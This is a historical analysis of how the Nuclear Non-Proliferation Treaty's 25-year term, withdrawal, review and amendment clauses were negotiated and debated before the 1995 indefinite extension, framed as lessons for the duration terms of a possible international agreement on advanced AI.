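# The 1995 indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and duration terms for an AI agreement

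## The treaty and its rules on time

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments began signing it on 1 July 1968 in London, Moscow and Washington, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. Almost every state has since joined. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and its status is in dispute.

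The NPT originally required its parties to meet after 25 years and decide how much longer it would run. They met in New York in April and May 1995, made the treaty permanent, and adopted a package of political commitments on disarmament, future reviews and the Middle East. Like the NPT's drafters, anyone drafting an international agreement on advanced AI would have to decide how long the obligations last, how the parties judge compliance, how the text can change, and how a party can leave.

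### The exchange

The treaty divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that definition: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, or non-nuclear state for short. Because the date is fixed, a country that tests a bomb later cannot join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state.

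The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has a preamble and eleven articles, five of which contain the core of the deal. Article I commits the five nuclear-weapon states not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states get them. Article II commits the non-nuclear states not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, known as "safeguards", on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Article IV preserves every party's right to use nuclear energy peacefully and commits those that can to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties, not only the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

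*The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Bunn 2003), a history by an American arms control lawyer, traces the deal to a narrower idea. In 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution under which states with nuclear weapons would keep control of them and states without would neither receive nor make them. These are roughly the terms of Articles I and II, and they gave the states without weapons nothing in return. The three nuclear powers at the negotiations (the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom) later agreed to add help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of future talks on halting the arms race and reducing their weapons. According to Bunn, that promise, Article VI, was added to win the support of the non-nuclear states.

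Some states did not think this was enough. India had taken an active part in the negotiations but wanted to keep the option of building a bomb because China already had one. Pakistan stayed out because India did, and Israel also refused to join.

The states that did join still disagree about how much weight each part of the treaty carries. One school holds that the NPT is mostly about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, as its name suggests, and objects to the usual description of three equal "pillars" (non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use). Many non-nuclear governments, especially in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states outside the Cold War alliances, hold that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states owe them disarmament as their side of a bargain. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, took a similar view in May 2026. According to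 the UN's account, she called non-proliferation and disarmament "two sides of the same coin" and told the five that they were wrong to expect one without the other.

### Five rules about time and change

Article X, paragraph 2 required the parties to hold a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force and decide whether it would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The 25-year term was a compromise between governments that wanted a treaty without limit and governments that did not. The decision needed a majority of all parties, not only those attending, and the five nuclear-weapon states had no special vote. The paragraph does not include ending the treaty among the choices, and it has no provision for what happens if no majority forms.

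A treaty's duration is how long it binds its parties, while renewal is a decision to begin another term. Article X.2 combined a first term of 25 years with one compulsory renewal decision. If the parties had chosen fixed periods in 1995, they might have committed themselves to further renewal decisions. They instead extended the treaty indefinitely, and its text requires no further renewal decision.

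Under Article X, paragraph 1, a party may leave if it judges that "extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty covers have put its supreme interests in danger. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and state what the events are. Each state makes this decision alone, without needing approval from any court, conference or council, so the notice period does little more than give the other parties time to change the state's mind or prepare a response.

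North Korea is the only state to have used the withdrawal clause. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' reference summary, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, gives the sequence. North Korea announced its withdrawal on 12 March 1993, citing military exercises that it called a rehearsal for nuclear war and an IAEA demand to inspect two suspect sites. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but the last day of its notice in 1993. It is generally considered to have left on 10 April 2003, after a new three-month notice period, though the parties issued no joint statement at the time to settle the question.

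Iran may be the next state to withdraw. In September 2026, 130 members of its parliament signed a statement calling for withdrawal under Article X. The Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* lists their grounds, which include attacks on nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards and the killing of nuclear scientists. Iran was still a party in early October, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. Such attacks fit Article X's requirement of "extraordinary events" fairly easily. A government that complained of slow disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states would have a harder time, because slow progress is hard to describe as an event.

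Article VIII, paragraph 3 required one conference, in Geneva five years after entry into force, "to review the operation of this Treaty". After that, a majority of the parties could ask for another at five-year intervals. The parties have kept up the series, and *NPT Review Conference 2026* (2026), from the Indian defence think-tank MP-IDSA, bases the present system on this paragraph and one of the 1995 decisions. The article contains no power to punish or suspend a party, or to end the treaty. By custom the conferences try to adopt their final documents by consensus, so a handful of states can block one, whereas the extension decision under Article X.2 needed only a majority. Stoiber's *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000* (2003) counts three agreed declarations from the first six conferences.

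Amending the treaty is the hardest of all. Under Article VIII, paragraphs 1 and 2, any party may propose an amendment, and the depositary states (the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, which hold the treaty's official documents) must call a conference if a third of the parties ask for one. A majority of all parties must then approve the amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party that was on the IAEA's Board of Governors on the day the proposal was circulated. A majority that meets the same conditions must also ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and even then it binds only the parties that have ratified it. With 191 parties, 64 can force a conference and 96 make a majority, but any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment. Extending the treaty was much easier, because in 1995 a bare majority could have done it over the objections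 of all five.

Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. The parties undertake to pursue negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The only reference to time, "at an early date", applies to the arms race and not to disarmament. Read literally, the article requires the parties to negotiate but not to reach a result. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the judges of the International Court of Justice held unanimously that the parties must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but they set no deadline for doing so.

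### Judging a record and ending a treaty

All five rules bear on whether the NPT is working and whether it will last, so they are easy to confuse, especially review and duration. The 1985 review conference shows how much those two differ. Its *Final Declaration of the Third Review Conference of the NPT 1985* (1985) noted "with satisfaction" that the commitments in Articles I to III had been met, meaning that the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty had not passed weapons on and the non-nuclear members had not acquired them. (The only nuclear-weapon states in the treaty at the time were the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom; France and China joined in 1992.) But according to *Fragile consensus on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the same document declared the treaty's arms control objectives unfulfilled and called on the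 nuclear-weapon states to try to end the arms race as quickly as possible.

The parties, including those three nuclear powers, had agreed in writing that one half of the exchange was being honored and the other was not. Every duty in the treaty still stayed in force. Its first term had ten years left, and a non-nuclear state that stopped admitting inspectors the next day would have been in breach.

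The treaty stays in force however many of its reviews fail. The 1995 conference had to both review the treaty and decide on its extension. It made the treaty permanent even though, according to a United Nations history of the conferences, it could not agree on a review. When the May 2026 review became the third in a row to end without an agreed document, Nakamitsu reminded reporters that the legal obligations remained. A failed review may still damage confidence in the treaty. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called this one "disastrous for this regime".

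### What the 25-year decision was for

The two main duties in the exchange are equally binding in law. According to a chair's summary of one preparatory meeting, published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, the parties reaffirmed that each article binds them "at all times and in all circumstances". The duties differ in how they could be applied in practice.

A non-nuclear state's duty not to acquire nuclear weapons began on the day it joined the treaty. Article III required it to start negotiating an inspection agreement with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the day it joined if that was later. The agreement had to be in force within eighteen months of the start of talks. States did not always meet these deadlines, and the inspections were far from perfect. Bunn notes that inspectors rarely asked to look beyond the sites a country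 had declared, and that Iraq's hidden weapons programme came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. Still, the IAEA had staff and a budget to check compliance, and its board could report a state to the Security Council.

Article VI contains no schedule, numerical targets or inspectors, so the five nuclear-weapon states and their critics have been able to disagree for decades about whether the five are negotiating in good faith. The United Nations history identifies the fulfilment of Article VI as a central dispute at the conferences that failed. Flatoff and Kimball write that in 2026 the five were still working together to remove specific disarmament actions from the draft. The promise still has some value. UNODA (2010) describes the NPT as the only multilateral treaty with a binding commitment to disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states, and this is still true in effect because none of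 the five has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

A non-nuclear state that thought the five nuclear-weapon states were not keeping their side of the treaty could complain at a review, but the review had no power to compel them. It could propose an amendment setting a deadline, but any one of the five could block it. It could withdraw, but it would then lose the treaty's protections along with its burdens, and its neighbours might well suspect its intentions. The conference under Article X.2 was the only occasion fixed in advance at which the parties had to make a decision about the treaty as a whole, and the five, with five votes among well over a hundred, could not decide the outcome alone.

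In May 1995 the non-nuclear states made the treaty permanent, without a vote, while the dispute over Article VI was still going on. This raises the questions of why a majority with so much say over the treaty's future gave up the set date for deciding it, and whether what it got in return was worth the loss.

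## Why the drafters settled on twenty-five years, 1965–1968

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT and jointly chaired the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which negotiated it in Geneva. Both at first proposed a treaty without a time limit. They accepted a conference after 25 years to decide the treaty's future because several non-nuclear states with advanced nuclear industries, above all Italy and West Germany, objected to giving up nuclear weapons for ever.

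### The joint preference for unlimited duration

The American draft of 17 August 1965 would have kept the treaty in force "indefinitely", subject to a right of withdrawal. The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 called for "unlimited duration", repeating the wording of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts, which kept the Soviet phrase and added an American requirement that a withdrawing state notify the UN Security Council and give its reasons.

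Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* traces the clause through these drafts. He wrote it in 1989 as general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and favoured a permanent treaty, so his conclusions are partly advocacy, but he quotes the texts in full. He points out that earlier arms control treaties had no end date. The test ban had unlimited duration, the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America was permanent, and lawyers assumed the same of the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties, which have no duration clause.

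West Germany gave the Soviet Union a particular reason to want a long treaty. The fullest account of the bargaining is the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a secret official history released in 2018. It reports that officials in Washington concluded in January 1968 that Moscow had first valued the treaty mainly as an extra control on West Germany, and later saw wider benefits in it. A German promise that expired after a few years would have been of little use to Moscow. When Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the question of duration in June 1967, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko replied that the treaty must last for a long time. He also told Rusk that the treaty discriminated against the non-nuclear states and that the two governments should admit it.

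### The conversation of 5 July 1967

Italy tried to change the withdrawal clause before the joint draft was public. Rinaldo Petrignani, a counselor at its embassy in Washington, met Robert Kranich and Arthur Stillman of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) on 5 July 1967 to hear the American reply. ACDA's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967) contains a record of the meeting, the American talking paper and Italy's three proposed wordings.

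The draft already provided for a conference to review the treaty after five years, and Italy wanted parties to be able to leave after this conference. Under Italy's first wording, a state that raised no objection after the review would count as having confirmed its membership, but the text did not explain how an objecting state would leave. The second wording kept the phrase "unlimited duration" but applied it only to parties that tacitly confirmed their membership. A party that did not want to confirm would have six months after the conference to notify the depositary states, and would leave three months after that. Neither version required a state to give a reason for leaving.

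The third wording used the same timetable but let a party leave only if the party itself judged that the purposes in the preamble or the provisions of the treaty were not being fulfilled. The joint draft that the superpowers submitted seven weeks later still mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, so this wording would probably have let a non-nuclear state leave if it thought the nuclear powers were disarming too slowly.

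The talking paper rejected all three. It argued that a free exit after the review would turn the NPT into a five-year treaty, which was too unstable a basis for non-proliferation or further disarmament. The Soviet Union would refuse anyway, because it held that only a threat to a country's supreme interests could justify leaving. The paper also warned that early departures might ruin the treaty and force its members to negotiate a new one. Governments would bring new demands to the talks, and more states might acquire nuclear weapons before the new treaty took effect. No country had to sign, the paper added, but one that did should take its obligations seriously. A party that wanted changes could raise them at the review and propose amendments. This option was worth little, since both versions of the amendment clause then under discussion gave every nuclear-weapon state a veto.

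The remaining argument concerned what governments would do before the five years were up. If any member could leave on a known date without giving a reason, one that wanted a bomb could do most of the work while the treaty was in force. That work would be lawful, because power reactors and stocks of plutonium also have civilian uses. The state could then leave at the first opportunity and have a weapon soon afterwards. Its neighbour might not want a bomb, but it could not tell what the first state intended, and if it waited to find out it would be years behind. It would therefore start preparing as well, which would give the first state a further reason to continue. ACDA's paper said that nations might feel they had no alternative but to hedge against others doing the same.

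Petrignani doubted this. He thought inspections would show whether parties were keeping the treaty, including whether they were preparing to build weapons. Kranich answered that the treaty prohibited only the manufacture of weapons, because governments would never agree to a ban on preparations and nobody could police one. Inspectors were there to make sure that no nuclear material went into weapons, and until some did, they had no way to detect preparations. Petrignani replied that he had never quite understood the "eight months pregnant" argument until then.

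The phrase refers to a state that has lawfully done nearly all the work of building a bomb. Kranich's reasoning was a sound objection to a five-year exit, and an AI agreement with a known end date would face a similar problem. But the NPT would have this problem even without an end date, because its withdrawal clause lets a state leave on three months' notice. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents, includes a 1968 warning by a State Department analyst that a country could reach "nuclear pregnancy" legally, withdraw, and acquire weapons quickly. The analyst recommended that the United States keep a presence around the world so that vulnerable countries would not feel pressed to build bombs. Unlimited duration removed the one date on which every member could leave without giving a reason, but it did not restrict the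 lawful preparations.

### The case against a promise without end

Italy raised the matter again on 22 August 1967, when its ambassador, Egidio Ortona, told Rusk that a permanent commitment by the non-nuclear states would imply a political disparity between them and the nuclear powers. Italy wanted a renewable 15-year term. In Geneva its delegate also argued that later generations would live in a very different technological setting. He warned that a treaty that could not adjust would be an "iron corset" and might burst.

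Switzerland combined the two arguments in a note to the Committee. The Swiss government found it hardly conceivable that a state would bind itself forever in a field that changed as fast and as unpredictably as nuclear science, and it preferred a fixed period followed by a conference to decide on renewal. The nuclear-weapon states could use that period to limit their armaments, and if they achieved nothing, the other states could not be expected to bind themselves indefinitely. A fixed term would therefore help with uncertainty and give the non-nuclear states leverage over the nuclear ones, though a country could want it for the first reason without any interest in disarmament.

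NATO members could leave the alliance from 1969, while the NPT would bind West Germany for 25 years. West German officials feared that they might lose American protection while still obliged not to build their own bomb. Under Secretary of State Eugene Rostow replied that any fundamental change in NATO's security guarantee would justify withdrawing from the NPT. Brazil mainly wanted to use nuclear explosives for civil engineering, and one of its ambassadors described the treaty as a 25-year technological freeze.

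Supporters of unlimited duration could point to the withdrawal clause. Graham argues that treaties contain such clauses precisely because nobody can foresee the future. That is a reasonable answer to Germany's worry, since the collapse of an alliance is an event that affects a country's supreme interests. It is a much weaker answer to Italy and Brazil, because neither an industry's slow decline nor slow disarmament is an "extraordinary event."

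### How twenty-five years entered the text

The figure of 25 years predates the joint draft. On 21 June 1967 Rusk told Gromyko that some countries wanted a 25-year limit, though the American record does not name them. Two months later he told Ortona that the Soviet Union would probably not accept less than 25 years. In September Italy's president, Giuseppe Saragat, suggested 20 years, and Spain proposed the same the following February. On 24 October 1967 Soviet delegates in Geneva, speaking personally, told Samuel De Palma of the American delegation that they saw some merit in deciding on extension after a long enough period, but that anything below 25 years was not worth considering.

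The National Security Archive describes the 25 years as an American concession to Italy and West Germany. It was a concession in principle, but 25 years was the shortest term Soviet diplomats were prepared to discuss. Nothing in the American history suggests that anyone worked out how long governments would need to judge the treaty, though the records are American and contain little about Moscow's reasoning.

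The harder question was who would decide, and what they could decide. Italy's formal amendment of 24 October 1967 gave the treaty a duration of "X years". After that, it would renew automatically for further terms of the same length, except for any government that had given six months' notice that it was leaving. Renewal would need no vote, so it would not reopen the whole negotiation. But each state could leave at the end of a term without giving a reason. Kranich had warned Petrignani about the same arrangement with a shorter wait before states could leave.

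Three days earlier, the American delegation had sent Washington two possible compromises. Under the first, a conference would decide by majority vote whether the parties had the right to leave after 25 years. The delegation expected a majority to refuse if the treaty was working, and it noted that the Germans and Italians would not regard this as a real right to end their obligations. Under the second, each state could leave after 25 years, but only after hearing the discussion at the conference, which the delegation thought would make arbitrary departures less likely. The delegation wrote that such a treaty would contain the proliferation problem for as long as anyone could reasonably foresee.

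American officials disagreed about how far to accommodate the allies on duration. The State Department's European bureau wanted to tell Italy that Washington would support a duration clause in principle. ACDA's acting director feared that the allies would then expect to approve the wording, causing further delay. The US mission to NATO argued for meeting the Italians and Germans on duration because the inspection negotiations might go badly for them, so some officials saw the clause partly as compensation for the article on inspections. On 30 November Washington authorised the more generous option, which gave each state its own right to leave, and on 2 December ACDA's director, William Foster, proposed it to the Soviet side.

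Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet delegate, then asked whether the treaty would continue or lapse if the conference could not reach a decision. The Americans thought a deadlock was a remote possibility and first answered that the conference would presumably go on until it decided. They later recommended telling the Soviets that the treaty would stay in force indefinitely until the parties made a decision, because the text set no fixed duration. The final wording does not specify what happens without a decision, which left room for a later dispute over whether the treaty would "expire" in 1995.

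On 15 December Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet co-chairman, wondered whether other states would demand shorter periods once they heard the number 25. Foster answered that the proposal did not limit the treaty to 25 years but only provided for extending it after that.

The Soviet reply came in mid-January 1968 and contained what is now Article X.2. The Soviets kept the conference and the majority vote but deleted two sentences from the American text that gave each party an explicit right to leave after the conference. According to the U.S. Department of State history, Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, objected that a state that wanted to leave after 25 years would now depend on the will of the majority or on the existing withdrawal clause. Roshchin responded that the article should not mention withdrawal twice, and that after 25 years it would not matter how anyone described it.

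Fisher recommended accepting the text, while reserving the right to propose changes. Washington agreed, provided the Soviets accepted the American wording on inspections, which had held up the treaty for months. The Soviets did, and on 18 January 1968 the two governments presented identical drafts to the Committee. Italy had asked for a date on which each state could decide for itself, but the drafts set a date on which a majority would decide for everyone.

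This also dealt with most of the hedging problem. No government could count on the treaty ending in 1995, or on being free to walk away then. Under Graham's reading, the conference could set an end date only by choosing a further fixed period, and the treaty would run until that period ended. The incentive to prepare for the treaty's end would return if a majority ever chose one final term.

Egypt, which had supported unlimited duration, told the Committee on 20 February that it would accept the new paragraph provided that it did not allow termination after 25 years. Italy tried once more that day to change the clause, proposing that every party be free to withdraw every 25 years, but Washington doubted that the Committee would support this. The duration clause did not change before the treaty opened for signature in July.

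The opponents of unlimited duration did gain something in the clause on reviews. The Soviet Union had resisted regular conferences because it thought they contradicted a treaty of unlimited duration. The Americans wanted them because a government that could air its complaints might feel less need to leave. A new joint draft on 11 March 1968 gave a majority of the parties the right to call further reviews.

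### Australia and the limits of a long term

Some governments thought even 25 years was too long. When Rusk visited Canberra in April 1968, Prime Minister John Gorton told him that Australia should not give up the nuclear option for that long without knowing how the situation in its region would develop. He also doubted that it could count on the United States if another country attacked Australia with nuclear weapons or threatened to. A German government spokesman had been milder in January, welcoming the duration article but calling 25 years "rather long".

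Washington sent a team to Canberra that included George Bunn, the ACDA general counsel who later wrote a history of the treaty. The Australians wanted to know how far they could go towards a weapon without violating the treaty, because they feared falling behind if India or Japan left it without warning. The Americans told them that they could enrich uranium and stockpile nuclear material under inspection, and could study the metallurgy of plutonium in the laboratory. Making initiators, the components that start the chain reaction, would look suspicious, and building a prototype would clearly be a violation. Washington gave Australia this advice in writing in May and later put it on the public record during the Senate hearings on the treaty.

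Gorton's objection was a strong argument for a shorter term, but his officials' questions pointed to a strong reason to avoid one. Uncertainty about Asia made Australia reluctant to promise anything for 25 years, and it also made Australia want to stay close to a bomb while the treaty was in force. A five-year term would have given it an earlier date to prepare for. But the Australians were already hedging against a sudden withdrawal, which a treaty of any length would allow. Australia signed in 1970 and ratified in 1973, after the Labor Party, which was less afraid of outside threats, had come to power.

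### Koremenos's learning model

Barbara Koremenos, an American political scientist, offered a general explanation for such clauses in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), with the NPT as her main case. In her model, states expect to gain from an agreement but are uncertain how it will divide the gains between them. A state that fears being locked into a bad deal may refuse to sign a permanent agreement. A limited term solves this problem by letting the parties try the agreement, see who benefits, and renegotiate.

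Renegotiation is burdensome, however, and experience can mislead because results also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which Koremenos calls noise. The more noise there is, the less states learn from a trial period. The model therefore predicts that states will limit an agreement's duration when they are very uncertain about how the gains will be divided, but will be less inclined to do so when renegotiation is very burdensome or noise is high.

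A standard statistical result, simpler than her model, illustrates the effect of noise. Suppose a treaty gives one side an average yearly advantage that nobody knows at the start, and each year's result is this advantage plus a random disturbance. If both are normally distributed, then after T years the parties have resolved a fraction T / (T + r) of their initial uncertainty, where r is the variance of the disturbance divided by the variance of their initial estimate. When r is 25, five years resolve only a sixth of the uncertainty, and 25 years resolve half. When results are this noisy, parties gain little from a short trial and may do better with a long first term and a single renegotiation.

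Koremenos concludes that the NPT's members adopted the solution her model predicts, and much of the negotiating record fits. Italy, Switzerland and Brazil argued that they could not tell what burdens the treaty would impose on them as technology changed, and Switzerland asked for a fixed period followed by a conference on renewal. The American talking paper of July 1967 is largely about the drawbacks of renegotiation. The final text combined a long first term with a single decision on extension, as one would expect if uncertainty was high, learning was slow and a new negotiation would be painful.

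The choice of 25 years is weaker evidence for the model. The parties settled on that number because Soviet diplomats would not go lower, and the clause passed as part of a trade over inspections. A model in which states choose the best term for learning could still describe the result, but the negotiators reached it by bargaining over who would sign. Australia and West Germany also worried that their neighbours would arm or their allies leave, which is a different fear from an unfair division of gains. A trial period does not obviously settle such worries and, according to the hedging argument, can make them worse, because an approaching end date changes how governments behave during the trial.

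The model and the treaty differ most in what the parties could do once they had learned how the bargain turned out. In the model, they renegotiate the terms. Article X.2 let them decide only how much longer the existing terms would last, and Graham argues that the conference could not attach new substantive conditions without amending the treaty. If a majority concluded after 25 years that the nuclear-weapon states had the better of the bargain, it could threaten to extend the treaty only briefly, but it would need the consent of all five of those states to change the terms.

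## Reviews, deadlines and the options before the 1995 conference

The parties reviewed the NPT in 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990, before Article X.2 required them to decide how long it would last. At each review non-nuclear states complained about the slow pace of disarmament, and the three nuclear-weapon states then in the treaty could ignore these complaints at little risk. In 1995, however, a majority could vote for a short extension. Governments therefore began to argue about what would happen if no majority formed, which kinds of extension the treaty allowed, and what the nuclear-weapon states should offer in return for a long one.

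### Four reviews and the test ban

The NPT had 91 parties when the first review conference met in Geneva in May 1975. According to *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, a summary by the conference-monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and most of their allies wanted to discuss adding members and improving inspections. Most non-aligned and neutral states wanted to examine whether every party was keeping the treaty. Some also complained that countries outside the treaty could import nuclear equipment without opening all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspectors, as members had to. The parties still agreed on a final declaration, in which they welcomed the first US–Soviet agreements limiting strategic weapons but expressed serious concern that the arms race had "continued unabated".

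The 1980 conference ended without a declaration, mainly because its participants disagreed about Article VI. Many non-nuclear states wanted an early ban on all nuclear tests and wanted the superpowers to ratify SALT II, their 1979 agreement on strategic weapons.

The main grievance at the 1985 review conference was that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had not continued the test ban talks they held from 1977 to 1980. The non-aligned and neutral states had drafted resolutions calling for a moratorium on tests and a freeze on nuclear arms, but they agreed not to ask for a vote, which would have ended any hope of consensus. The conference printed both drafts next to its final declaration, which found that the treaty's arms control objectives had not been fulfilled.

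The 1990 conference failed over the test ban. The parties, by then 140, agreed that all testing should stop eventually but disagreed on how and when. The conference's Peruvian president made a late attempt at a compromise, which failed.

CSSS JMCNS's *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (2019), a briefing paper from research centres in London and Monterey, California, describes a test ban as the non-aligned states' "litmus test" of whether the nuclear-weapon states were complying. Governments could argue for years about whether someone was negotiating in good faith, but it would be clear whether a test-ban treaty existed. Bunn (1994), writing on the options for extension, notes that a test ban was at the top of the agenda that disarmament negotiators in Geneva adopted after finishing the NPT in 1968, and that for some years the United States did not negotiate seriously on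 it.

As 1995 approached, the non-aligned states tied this demand to the treaty's duration. At their 1992 summit they called for an end to nuclear testing and weapons production, and a promise to eliminate nuclear weapons by a fixed date, as part of the coming review and extension. Some proposed extending the treaty by only two years if no test ban was ready by 1995. Negotiations on a ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. Bunn thought that without agreed language on at least the ban's scope and duration, there might not be enough votes in 1995 to do anything except adjourn.

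The nuclear-weapon states could point to large reductions by then. The United States and Russia were dismantling many warheads every year, and under the START agreements they had agreed to cut their strategic warheads to about 3,000 each. Critics could instead compare warhead numbers with those from around the time Article VI came into force. Bunn calculated that even after both START treaties took full effect, each country would have about 2,200 warheads on its land- and sea-based strategic missiles, compared with fewer than 2,000 at that earlier time.

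### Would the treaty expire?

In 1988 two governments told the UN General Assembly that the NPT would end in 1995. On 9 June India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, called for a new treaty to replace the NPT, "which expires in 1995". His treaty would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to eliminating their weapons by 2010, and all other states to never acquiring any. India had no vote on the extension because it was not a member of the NPT, but Nigeria did. On 20 October Nigeria's representative asked for a protocol containing legally binding security assurances. Without one, he said, there might be "no incentive" for some non-nuclear states to endorse extending the treaty "when it expires in 1995".

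Graham quoted both statements in his 1989 article to refute them. He argued that if the conference did not meet or could not decide, the treaty would continue until a majority decided otherwise, and that the conference could not make extension depend on new conditions. He worried that the Indian and Nigerian reading, if it prevailed, would strengthen governments that wanted to end the treaty or to press the nuclear-weapon states by threatening to end it.

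The wording of Article X.2 gives India and Nigeria some support. The conference had to choose between making the treaty permanent and having it "extended for an additional fixed period or periods". The words "extended" and "additional" suggest that a first period was about to run out, and Graham himself wrote that the treaty had entered into force for 25 years. But nothing in Article X.2 ends the treaty, and both choices prolong it. Automatic expiry also fits poorly with the timing. The conference was to meet 25 years after entry into force, on or after 5 March 1995. If the treaty had lapsed that day, the conference would have had nothing to extend.

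Graham's argument about a deadlock has less support in the treaty's text, which does not mention one. He relied on the negotiating record, in which, he said, no country had ever argued that the treaty would end after 25 years. His reading weakens the majority requirement, because a minority that wanted a permanent treaty could get something very close to one by preventing any decision.

The same problem came up when governments discussed whether the 1995 conference could adjourn. *Issues at the 1995 NPT Conference* (1994), a Programme for Promoting Nuclear Non-Proliferation (PPNN) report on a seminar for diplomats, states that the treaty would stay in full effect during a recess. The recess would have to be fairly short, it adds, because a long one would amount to deciding on a long or indefinite extension. Graham would probably answer that a deadlock, unlike a vote for permanence, would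 leave a later majority free to choose a fixed period.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether a majority could end the treaty on purpose. Mohammed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who had taken part in the negotiations and presided over the 1985 review, concluded that the conference could not terminate the treaty but could extend it for one fixed period, after which it would expire. Another scholar, George Fischer, found the text ambiguous but thought it allowed a majority to end the treaty after 25 years. Graham tried to reconcile Fischer's view with his own by interpreting Fischer's view as a power to set a future end date. He admitted that a one-week extension would be technically acceptable, though contrary to the spirit of the clause, so on his reading a majority could have ended the treaty almost at once.

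His claim about conditions was better supported. Article X.2 lets a majority choose only a length of time, and a new obligation would have needed an amendment, which any nuclear-weapon state could block. But the text did not prevent the parties from making political promises at the same conference. PPNN also reports a contested view that the wording was loose enough for a majority to go beyond the listed choices.

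No court had settled what would happen to the treaty if the parties failed to agree, and the question mattered a great deal to the bargaining. If a deadlock meant that the treaty expired, its supporters would need a majority to save it, and every absent or undecided government would in effect count against them. If Graham was right, a deadlock would preserve the treaty, and its critics would need a majority to shorten it. Even some strong supporters did not write as though they could rely on a deadlock. Bunn, for example, warned in 1994 that the bargain would be lost if the parties did not extend the treaty in 1995.

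### The options

Indefinite extension meant the treaty would have no end date and the parties would never have to vote on its duration again. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, NATO, the European Union, the Group of Seven industrial democracies and the South Pacific Forum all wanted this. They argued that governments would be less tempted to prepare for a world without the treaty if they knew it would last. According to PPNN, nuclear industry leaders in the few developing countries interested in nuclear power also thought permanence would help them persuade suppliers and international lenders to support new reactors. China said it wanted "a smooth extension" and kept its distance from the other four nuclear-weapon states. Japan supported permanence, but the Group of Seven reportedly had to add references to universal membership and arms reductions to its 1993 statement to win Japan's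 agreement.

Many non-nuclear states thought a permanent treaty would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons forever. Bunn also expected opposition from governments without a nuclear-armed ally. He estimated that well over two-thirds of the parties had no such ally, and asked why they should give up the bomb permanently in an uncertain world.

A single fixed period would have extended the treaty once and then ended it, as a sunset clause does. Some governments suggested another 25 years. Nigeria preferred 10 to 15 years, and Mexico's chief negotiator, Miguel Marín Bosch, suggested about 10, during which the nuclear-weapon states should agree to a worldwide ban on their weapons. Supporters of a two-year extension planned another conference in 1997 to decide what came next.

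Bunn objected that Article X.2 provides for only one extension conference, so there was a strong case that a second would be illegal. The treaty might then end in 1997 even if most parties wanted to keep it. He also thought that such a short term would encourage the kind of hedging that American officials had warned Italy about in 1967.

Bunn proposed a rolling extension of 25-year periods, each following the last automatically unless a majority voted to stop. He based this on the word "periods" in Article X.2. The plural would be pointless unless the parties could make a decision between periods, because two 25-year periods without one would be the same as a single 50-year period. In his view, the drafters had taken the idea of successive periods from Italy's 1967 proposal, rejected its easy individual exit, and left the parties a way to end the treaty as a group. A later conference that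 stopped the renewals would not be a second extension conference, because the 1995 conference would already have made the basic decision.

He thought this would reassure states that wanted a lasting treaty and preserve the leverage of those that wanted disarmament. Iran and Indonesia also wanted successive periods, but *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995) reports that the non-aligned governments did not agree on 25-year periods until the conference was under way. In January 1995 South Africa proposed a different version, in which the parties would have to vote for each new period before it could begin. According to the Acronym Institute, this proposal failed to unite a significant number of non-aligned states behind a 25-year rolling extension.

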